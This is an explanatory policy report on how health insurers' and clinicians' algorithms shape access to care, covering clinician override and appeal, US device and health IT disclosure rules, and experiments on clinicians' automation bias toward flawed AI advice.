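# When Health Care Algorithms Decide Who Gets Care: Clinician Override, Explanation and Appeal

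## How a recommendation becomes a decision about care

Health care algorithms are computer programs that turn information about a patient into a result someone can act on, such as a risk score, a suggested treatment or a predicted length of stay. Some follow rules that people wrote. Others use machine learning to find statistical patterns in past cases. Clinicians consult these programs when they choose a treatment. Insurers and public agencies use them to decide which care to pay for, and for how long.

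Decision support is software output that informs a clinician who remains free to decide otherwise. An entitlement decision grants, refuses, limits, ends or ranks a person's access to care or to payment for it. The same program can supply decision support at one time and an entitlement decision at another. A coverage algorithm is software that an insurer or public payer uses to approve, refuse, shorten or set the amount of care it pays for. *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes the argument of Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University who uses this term.

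Most large US health insurers now use AI somewhere in their business. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common standards, surveyed 93 companies between November 2024 and January 2025, and 78 of them (84%) said they used it (NAIC, 2025, *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*). That figure includes uses such as marketing and fraud detection. The survey covers individual, employer and student policies but leaves out Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits. It also used a broad definition of AI that included generalized linear models, a family of regression methods much older than the current interest in AI (Humphreys, 2025, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*). The definition excluded fixed scorecards, which insurers can use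 to refuse care just as firmly.

### Who decides, and when

The treating clinician decides what to recommend, and the patient decides whether to accept it. The payer, which may be a private insurer, an employer's plan or a public agency, decides whether to pay for the care, often working through a contractor. Few people can afford surgery or a month in a nursing home themselves, so the payer's decision often determines whether the patient gets the care.

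In *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000), the US Supreme Court considered a health maintenance organization, which insures patients and also arranges their treatment. According to the LSU Law Center's summary, the court distinguished eligibility decisions, about whether the plan covers a condition, from treatment decisions, about how to diagnose and treat it, and found that such an organization's decisions most commonly mix the two.

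KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes several points at which a payer can review care. Prior authorization is approval sought before treatment, indicating that the payer expects to pay. Concurrent review takes place while the patient is receiving care, and claims review usually takes place after the bill arrives. These reviews are usually called utilization review when they consider whether care is medically justified. The US government's glossary entry *Preauthorization* states that prior approval is not a promise to cover the cost.

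The payer first checks whether the service needs approval, then whether the file is complete, and then whether the facts in it match the payer's criteria. If they match, the payer approves the request. Otherwise the file goes to a reviewer. In Medicare Advantage, a federal regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a physician or other suitably qualified professional to review any expected medical-necessity refusal before the plan issues it. Payers can use software at each step, and insurers told NAIC about tools that extract facts from scanned notes and tools that check records against clinical criteria. A patient who is refused can ask the payer to reconsider. People with private coverage can then take the dispute to a reviewer independent of the plan.

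Payers use medical necessity as the standard for deciding whether a treatment is justified for a given patient. Each policy has its own definition, according to the NAIC consumer guide *Health Care Bills*, though most describe the care that a prudent physician would give by professional standards. The National Academies' *Medical Necessity and Use of Evidence* traces much of the shared wording to the settlement of a lawsuit filed in 2000, in which Aetna, Cigna, Humana and other insurers agreed with about 900,000 physicians on a definition based on "prudent clinical judgment".

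Applying a standard like that takes judgment, and two careful physicians can read the same chart and disagree. For Medicare Advantage, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires that judgment to be based on the coverage criteria and on the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes (*Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*, 2024). A program that instead determines coverage from a larger data set does not comply.

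### Four questions

An output that a vendor or an insurer labels advisory can still end someone's care if the procedure around it gives nobody a real chance to stop it. The answers to four questions show how that procedure works.

1. What happens if nobody acts on the output? If care and payment carry on, the output is information. If payment stops unless somebody steps in, the output already works as a decision.
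2. Who may depart from it? The answer has to be a person or a post, because "the plan" cannot read a chart.
3. What does departing cost that person? A reviewer may have to write a justification, find a supervisor to sign it, or accept a worse performance score. People use a costly power less often, however complete it looks on paper.
4. What legal effect does the output have? Under the Medicare Advantage regulation, a refusal to provide or pay for care is an "organization determination", which the patient can contest. So is cutting short a course of treatment that the plan had authorized, and so is a delay that would harm the patient's health. Nothing in that list depends on how the plan arrived at its result.

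### A 17-day forecast in three uses

In a hypothetical case, an 81-year-old woman breaks her hip, has surgery and moves to a skilled nursing facility, which her Medicare Advantage plan pays for. On her second day, a program compares her age, diagnosis and mobility with the records of earlier patients and forecasts a stay of 17 days. If the forecast is a median, half of the earlier patients like her had left by day 17 and half stayed longer, and nobody can tell from the forecast which half she will be in.

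The facility's discharge planner sees the forecast, orders a walker, books a home therapist and asks the patient's son about the stairs. The health plan then uses the same forecast to schedule a nurse's review of her file on day 15. If things go badly, the plan's system treats day 17 as the end of coverage and generates a notice, which the facility gives her on day 15.

| | Planning discharge | Scheduling a review | Ending payment |
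|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | She stays and the plan keeps paying | The plan keeps paying, if it set no end date | Payment stops at day 17 |
| Who may depart | Anyone on her care team | The plan's nurse | The plan's reviewer, or later an appeal body |
| Cost of departing | A few phone calls | A changed calendar entry | A written justification for the reviewer |
| Legal effect | None | None by itself | A coverage decision she can appeal |

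The forecast becomes a decision about care when it sets the date payment ends. The model, its inputs and the resulting number, 17, are unchanged, but her care, which would have continued until somebody acted to stop it, now ends unless somebody acts to continue it.

The regulation on ending services, also in FindLaw's text, requires the facility to deliver the notice at least two days before the proposed end of services. The notice must state when coverage stops, when the patient starts to owe money and how she can file a fast-track appeal. If she stays without appealing, she must pay for her care after coverage stops. At a hypothetical price of $400 a day, ten more days would cost her $4,000.

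CMS gives a nearly identical case as an example of what a plan may not do. A plan may use software to help predict a length of stay, but it may not end care that follows a hospital stay based on the prediction alone. Before sending the notice, the plan must reassess the patient and find that she no longer needs that level of care. In the dispute over nH Predict, a real forecasting tool, an insurer allegedly failed to keep the prediction separate from the decision to end care.

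Using the forecast to schedule a review is harmless if the plan has authorized the stay until further notice. But a plan can also authorize care in fixed blocks. If it approved 17 days because the forecast was 17, coverage runs out when nobody does the review, so the review date is in effect an end date. The Medicare Advantage regulation treats coverage that lapses at the end of a preauthorized block as a termination, whether or not the patient agrees, and the plan stays liable until two days after she receives a valid notice. A payer not subject to such a rule could let the coverage expire without notifying the patient.

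### Override and escalation

Suppose the physician at the nursing facility thinks the woman needs to stay until day 27. She lives alone, up two flights of stairs, and cannot yet climb one. The physician cannot change the software's result, but can write this in the chart and telephone the plan. Asking someone else to change a result one cannot change oneself is called escalation. If the plan's medical director, who has probably never met the woman, then extends coverage to day 27, the director overrides the software by replacing its result with a different one that takes effect.

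The treating clinician and the payer's reviewer are both clinicians, so a rule that "a clinician decides" does not specify which one. The treating clinician examines the patient and owes her a duty, while the reviewer works from a file, applies the payer's criteria and answers to the payer. Payers have reasonable grounds for wanting a reviewer, since a treating clinician may earn more by treating more and does not see what else the same money is needed for. But the file can lack important information. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) notes that tools for judging when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data about social support at home, which is close to this physician's concern.

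A reviewer who has the power to override a recommendation does not necessarily use it. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a "toothless human-in-the-loop" and reports concerns that insurers press reviewers to follow the software's recommendation, and that a summary written by the software may give a reviewer the "right" answer in advance. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite other evidence that should have led the person to reject it, also makes overrides less likely.

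Oliva asks how much independence a reviewer must have to override a model, which Medicare's 2023 rule on coverage decisions does not specify. A strict standard would require an accountable clinician, meaning a named, qualified person who has the authority, information and time to decide, and who answers for the decision. The medical director in the example meets that standard only if the note about the stairs arrives and the day's caseload leaves time to read it.

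### Automatic approval and automatic refusal

A wrong approval costs the payer money and may expose a patient to treatment that does little good. The payer has the claims records and a strong incentive to look for such mistakes. A wrong refusal harms the patient and comes to light mainly if the patient appeals. Mello and colleagues report that few patients do, in part because the letters are hard to understand. A payer's own data will therefore undercount the errors that hurt patients most, and a model trained on those data can learn to treat uncontested refusals as correct.

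Volume also favors automating approvals. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to figures cited by Stanford Health Policy, so a program that can only approve requests could still handle much of the workload. Insurers' answers to regulators are consistent with this. Of 76 companies selling individual policies, 52 told NAIC that they use, plan to use or are exploring AI to review requests for approval, and 29 had it in production. Only 9 reported using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for denial, and 4 had it in production. One company described a model that either approves a request or sends it to a person for ordinary review.

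That design is safer, but the remaining requests wait longer, and they look doubtful to the reviewer because the clear cases have already been approved. Mello and colleagues propose that insurers attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-curated summary and recommended denial, even if this saves less time.

How often a person makes the decision is harder to establish. Of 84 companies, 54 told NAIC that none of their algorithms runs without human intervention, counting all uses of AI except generalized linear models. 57 companies reported at least some algorithms that suggest an answer to a person who then decides, but these figures don't show how freely that person decides. Claims can also be denied in bulk without AI. KFF describes a US Department of Labor case against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims automatically, without judging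 medical necessity for each claim. The case ended in a settlement and a compensation fund.

### Standardization and discretion

Without common criteria, two patients with the same fracture can get different decisions because different reviewers handled their cases, and the one with a persistent doctor or an articulate daughter does better. When a payer publishes written criteria, critics can challenge them. CMS requires Medicare Advantage plans to post their internal coverage criteria on a public website and forbids them to use AI to change those criteria over time. Mello and colleagues cite evidence that human reviewers, like older, non-AI programs, get many claims wrong.

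Patients also gain from speed. Insurers told state regulators in August 2025 that new data standards and AI tools should raise the share of approvals they give within minutes, when the file is complete, from about 20% to 80% in 2027, according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025). This is the industry's own projection, but even half that increase would spare many people a wait. Budgets are also limited. A public program that pays for ten unneeded days in a nursing home has less to spend on someone else's help at home, and an official who grants every sympathetic request leaves less for people who didn't ask.

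The argument for discretion is that medical necessity depends on what the individual patient needs, and no list of criteria can cover every circumstance, such as the stairs in a patient's home. A forecast is a weaker guide than a criterion because it is based on how long earlier patients stayed, and some of them may have left when their coverage ended rather than when they were well. But discretion is slow, and decisions vary with the person making them.

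Handling approvals and refusals separately eases much of the conflict. Publishing the criteria and quickly approving requests that plainly meet them provides much of the consistency and speed. The individual facts matter most when a request may be refused, and someone then needs the power to depart from the algorithm's output. The budget argument still applies, since a payer with fixed funds must refuse some requests. The payer can set the limit in a general rule or leave it to a reviewer's judgment of each case, and the patient can properly contest the result only if the notice states which was used.

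## Where US device law draws the line around advice to clinicians

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. If a developer intends a program to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease, FDA can require evidence of safety and effectiveness before the program goes on sale. In December 2016, Congress narrowed that power through the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including some decision support for clinicians.

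### The four criteria

A decision support program escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
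3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Congress wrote each criterion in terms of what the software is intended to do, so a program can qualify even if a physician never opens its explanation. Experiments can test whether physicians who do open it catch more errors.

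FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the guidance now in force. It does not bind developers, who may satisfy the statute in other ways, but it shows which products the agency means to pursue. The first two criteria concern a program's inputs. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Software that analyzes the stream remains a device. Likewise, a program can meet these criteria if it uses a clinician's written note that a heart tracing showed atrial fibrillation, but not if it analyzes the tracing itself.

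FDA interprets the criterion on recommendations to cover software that informs a clinician's judgment, but not software meant to replace or direct it. A ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation meets the criterion, but a specific diagnosis or treatment directive does not. Software that advises patients or family caregivers also fails because the statute mentions only professionals, although FDA has separate policies under which it leaves some low-risk products alone.

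The independent review requirement comes closest in the statute to protecting a clinician's freedom to depart from the software's advice. FDA recommends that developers meet it by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and describing in plain language the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should also give facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values. These recommendations also apply to proprietary software.

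Two of the agency's examples show that disclosure can determine whether a program is a device. Both programs list options for a clinician who has time to consider them. The first matches a patient's record to practice guidelines for end-stage kidney disease and lists treatments. It names the guidelines, shows how the patient's data fit the criteria for each option, and flags missing data, so it is not a device. The second lists follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm that its developer trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. This program is a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the independence of the validation data or the variables that most influenced the result.

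### What changed in January 2026

FDA issued its previous final guidance in September 2022. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA replaced it on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new text on January 29 to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The agency did not seek public comment first, which Mondaq's *A Busy Day In The (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

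The largest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In FDA's reading, such software still fails the third criterion, but the agency now intends not to enforce device requirements against it if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that FDA does not define that phrase. The developer will therefore be the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and a developer whose software names one option has an obvious interest in deciding that it is. The policy is also weaker than an exemption, because the software remains a device in law and FDA could withdraw the policy by revising the guidance.

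The same policy applies to risk scores. The 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which made the software a device. FDA now says it will leave alone a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA will still regulate the program if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours or adds genetic data with no established relevance to the prediction.

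FDA also changed how it treats urgent decisions. In 2022, support for a time-critical decision was enough to fail the third criterion. FDA now considers urgency under the criterion on independent review instead, as the FDA officials Faruq and Deoras explained in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) describes the change as adding flexibility. The gain looks small, because software must meet all four criteria and the guidance still states that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not allow independent review. FDA's reason is automation bias, which grows when a clinician has no time to weigh other information.

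Finally, FDA relaxed its guidance on what developers should disclose about their methods. A summary of the general approach is now enough if it lets the intended user understand the basis for the recommendation.

### Three products

The easy case is software that warns a physician when a newly prescribed drug interacts badly with one the patient already takes. FDA lists such warnings as outside device regulation when they rest on current drug labeling or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. The physician can read the label, disagree with the warning and prescribe the drug anyway. If the software were designed to block the prescription, its developer would have a harder time claiming the exemption, because the program would then direct the physician's judgment.

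An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output when nobody has time to study an algorithm. It remains a device even if it uses only ordinary chart entries and the developer publishes every detail of the model. The new policy on single recommendations does not change this, because that policy still requires independent review. A nurse may be entirely free to ignore the alarm, but FDA gives that freedom little weight if the nurse has no time to use it.

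A chatbot that recommends a single treatment may or may not be regulated as a device. For example, a physician might enter a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, and the chatbot might name an antibiotic. FDA includes software with those inputs and that output among the products it does not intend to regulate, if no other option is clinically appropriate. But the physician must also be able to review the recommendation independently, and the developer cannot easily list the inputs or validate the answers when users can ask anything and the answers vary. The physician also cannot judge how often the chatbot is wrong from a fluent explanation. The chatbot is a device if the physician uploads a chest X-ray for it to analyze, or if its developer intends it to recommend treatment directly to patients.

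FDA has not settled how to handle such products. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering how to assess a conversation that starts with information and drifts toward telling a patient what to do. It is also considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes the advice any less directive. One idea is to evaluate the software much as hospitals and licensing bodies evaluate physicians. FDA has received more than 500 comments, which offer conflicting advice (RAPS, *GenAI*). The discussion paper creates no new requirements, and FDA has not yet issued formal guidance.

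### Disclosure rules for health record software

Clinicians usually encounter predictive tools inside the electronic health record. A different federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies record software and has set the disclosure rules for these tools. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to join a Medicare program that affects their payments, and 99% of hospitals reported having it in 2024, according to The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

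ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalized in December 2023, covered predictive tools, which it defined as technology that derives relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis (Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the definition). From January 2025, developers who supplied such tools in certified software had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones:

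- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it was meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. They had to write the descriptions in plain language and show them on the screen or through a link. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC urged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" The attributes described the model as a whole, so a physician could learn from them which patients a readmission score had been tested on, but not why one patient's score was high.

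ONC has now repealed both the source attributes and the risk management requirements in a final rule, HTI-5, that takes effect on December 28, 2026 (The National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, 2026). It proposed the repeal in December 2025 and published the final rule on October 28, 2026. ONC kept many other criteria it had proposed to drop, and it left its criteria for electronic prior authorization unchanged.

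ONC relied on reports from developers that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Those developers bore the cost of providing it, and their reports covered only one group of readers. Hospitals can also use the information to choose a tool, set its thresholds and decide when to switch it off. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). A hospital that still wants the information can negotiate for it in its contract. Developers who want to stay outside device regulation also have a reason to explain their software to clinicians, but FDA's recommendations on how to do so are nonbinding.

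### Why payment software falls outside

Neither set of rules covers most of the software that insurers use to decide payment. ONC's requirements applied to developers of certified record software, not to models that insurers run in their own systems. FDA's authority depends on the software having a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, and an insurer can argue that its software only determines what the policy will pay for.

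The Cures Act may strengthen that answer. Another of its exclusions covers software for the "administrative support of a health care facility", and the statute's examples include processing claims information and determining eligibility for health benefits. This exclusion may not cover insurers' software, since an insurer is not obviously a health care facility, but the examples suggest that Congress thought of benefit decisions as administration.

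Device law can therefore treat the same calculation differently depending on how it is used. FDA discusses a program that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one of two pathways, conservative care or referral to a spine surgeon. When the program advises a clinician, FDA asks whether the clinician can review the basis for its advice. If an insurer used the same sorting to decide whether to pay for the surgeon, device law would generally not require anyone to show that basis to the insurer's reviewer or the patient.

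### Oliva's proposal to check coverage algorithms before use

To close this gap, Oliva argues in *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms* (2025) and related writing that coverage algorithms should pass a safety review before insurers use them, with monitoring afterward. Oliva's reason is that a refusal can harm a patient's health. The Regulatory Review reports that in a 2024 survey Oliva cites, 82% of physicians said delays in care can lead patients to abandon treatment. An algorithm that wrongly stops payment can do as much damage as one that recommends the wrong treatment, but usually only the second has to pass a test before use.

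Oliva then argues that the existing checks happen too late or rely on too little information. Developers and insurers invoke trade secrecy, which keeps outside researchers from validating the models. Insurers also have a financial reason to prefer a model that errs toward refusal. The few patients who appeal can wait months or years for a final decision. Oliva adds that a plan could use predictive models to identify expensive patients who are unlikely to live through a long appeal. This is an argument about incentives, and showing that a particular plan had acted on them would require evidence from that plan.

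In Oliva's view, state law does not fill the gap. Most state laws let insurers define medical necessity and do not require neutral experts to review the software, and states generally cannot regulate Medicare (Oliva). FDA has medical experts who could evaluate the algorithms for the whole country. According to The Regulatory Review's *Algorithms Deny Humans Health Care* (2025), Oliva argues that FDA already has the authority to do so. If others doubt that, FDA could interpret a product's "intended use" to include controlling access to treatment, or Congress could amend the statute.

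The statutory objection is serious. Oliva accepts that the definition of a medical device may be an obstacle, and the exclusion for administrative software makes a broad reading harder to defend. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so FDA would have to persuade a court that its reading was the best one. It would be much safer for Congress to amend the statute. FDA has also spent 2026 narrowing its oversight of decision support, so it seems unlikely to seek a larger role.

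FDA may also lack some of the expertise needed to review coverage decisions. Its staff could judge whether a forecast of recovery time is accurate, but they have less experience with the policy terms and payer's criteria that also determine coverage. There isn't always a correct answer to test against, because medical necessity takes judgment, and a test based on an insurer's past decisions would include the insurer's mistakes.

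Insurance regulators and CMS know the insurance side better than FDA does, and they can examine how a plan handles claims after it installs the software. Even if an FDA reviewer confirmed that the 17-day forecast for the woman with the broken hip was sound, her plan could still misuse it to end payment.

Requiring review before use would also add expense and delay. It would slow down useful software as well as harmful software, and developers might put off improvements to avoid another review. The expense would be hardest on small insurers, and some might switch to fixed rules to avoid review. A regulator could reduce the expense and delay by exempting software that can only approve requests.

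The objections apply more to FDA as the reviewer than to review itself. Oliva, in *How artificial intelligence controls your health insurance coverage*, also suggests that CMS and the states could require independent testing for safety, accuracy and fairness. This looks like the better approach for Medicare Advantage, because CMS already sets the rules for coverage decisions there and could require a plan to test both the model and the procedure that turns its output into a refusal. Private insurance would be harder, because each state could require a different test. Oliva thinks that prospect might lead insurers to support a single national standard.

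## Experiments on whether clinicians correct wrong recommendations

The US rules on decision support software and on Medicare Advantage refusals both rely on review by a professional, on the assumption that someone who is free to reject a wrong output will usually do so. Researchers have tested that assumption mainly in diagnosis, where they can plant an error and count how many clinicians correct it.

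### Biased predictions and highlighted X-rays

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, conducted between April 2022 and January 2023. The clinicians read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with test results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

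The clinicians first judged two cases alone. They then saw six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The explanations reduced that loss by about 2 points, which could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit remains possible.

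According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But clinicians still had to work out that bone density was a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which similar image explanations added little even to good advice. AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the influential areas raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement over the predictions alone.

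### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can generate explanations of their advice in ordinary prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians would catch errors in such a model's advice. The study recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources.

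The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations shown to half the physicians. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians who saw the unaltered recommendations, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. First-choice diagnoses were correct 76.1% of the time in the group shown errors and 90.5% in the other group. Using the chatbot was optional, and all the physicians had been trained in how it could fail. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

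The same team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as well as a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers calculated the ratings by averaging the output of three language models from different families.

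Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), the clearest success among the remedies. The traffic light flagged recommendations that deserved a closer look, and its success didn't depend on explaining the chatbot's reasoning. It would be less useful if all the models made the same mistake. The trial also doesn't show how much each signal contributed.

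### Reasons that persuade

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for advice from GPT-4, by then an old model. The researchers asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short text and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice and added none.

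Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, scoring 12.2 points above the group without AI and 7.2 points above the group given only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with only a diagnosis. With the ranked list, they gave the model's top diagnosis in 80.0%. Some of the gain also came from better advice, because the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis.

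Citations can be just as persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. After rating whether each passage supported the model's answer, they could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

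In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they judged that none of the citations supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 (34.8%) where they thought at least one did. A passage about the right disease can look like evidence without containing the fact needed to answer the question. The numbers are small, and because Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive-looking citations at random, the wrong answers that came with them may simply have been more plausible.

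Both experiments point to a possible limit of FDA's recommendation that developers describe the basis for their software's advice. Reading the reasons helps physicians use good advice, but it may not help them reject bad advice.

### Failing to notice and declining to depart

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of automation bias. People overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. They may miss the signs of an error, or notice them but trust the system more than themselves.

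Eye tracking provides some evidence that clinicians fail to notice an algorithm's errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers interpret mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With the tool, their eyes also settled on fewer points per second and for less time, though both changes were small. Chen's team describes the study as a pilot.

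The readers handled false alarms better. On healthy mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. A wrong mark at least draws the reader's eye to the place that needs checking, unlike a missing one. A payer's reviewer may similarly struggle to notice that a software summary omits the stairs in a patient's home.

The physicians in Chanda's experiment committed to an answer before they saw the model's, so they could hardly miss a disagreement. When they gave up a correct answer, they did so because they found the model's answer convincing or began to doubt themselves. They had no reason to fear a penalty, since the experiment didn't affect patients or careers.

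Clinicians can also notice an error but follow the tool anyway because overriding it is risky. There is little direct evidence of this. Five radiologists reading chest X-rays followed false alarms slightly more often when they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, but the group was too small to settle the question.

The remedy that will work depends on why a reviewer leaves an error uncorrected. A warning light may help a reviewer who hasn't noticed the error, but it won't help one who has noticed it and expects trouble for saying so.

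### How jurors judge disagreement

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how an AI's findings affect jurors' judgments of radiologists. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

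When both the radiologist and the AI had missed a bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient against the radiologist from one-half to one-third.

The verdict also depended on when the radiologist saw the AI's result. In a 2026 follow-up, 282 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist had wrongly overruled an AI that flagged a scan. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the result (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). Reading the scan first without the AI therefore gives some legal protection, but it takes time. Grayson Baird, a coauthor, warns that radiologists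 who find it too risky to disagree with the AI will order more follow-up tests, at a cost to patients and everyone who pays for care.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked US adults to judge the decision of a physician whose cancer patient was harmed by a chemotherapy dose. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times higher, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated the decision from 1 to 7, with higher scores for more reasonable conduct. When the AI recommended the standard dose, accepting its advice scored 5.77 and rejecting it scored 3.87. When it recommended the higher dose, accepting scored 5.09 and rejecting scored 4.55.

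Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. US adults again preferred physicians who accepted standard advice, but the gap was much smaller (5.45 to 4.74). German physicians, who more closely resemble the experts that German courts appoint, also preferred them (6.03 to 5.31). Every group judged accepting and rejecting unusual advice about equally reasonable.

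All these cases involve an injured patient, so jurors never see a patient who did well because a physician rejected the software's advice. The experiments therefore measure blame after harm, but the overall risk of being sued also depends on how often each choice causes harm.

### What malpractice law requires

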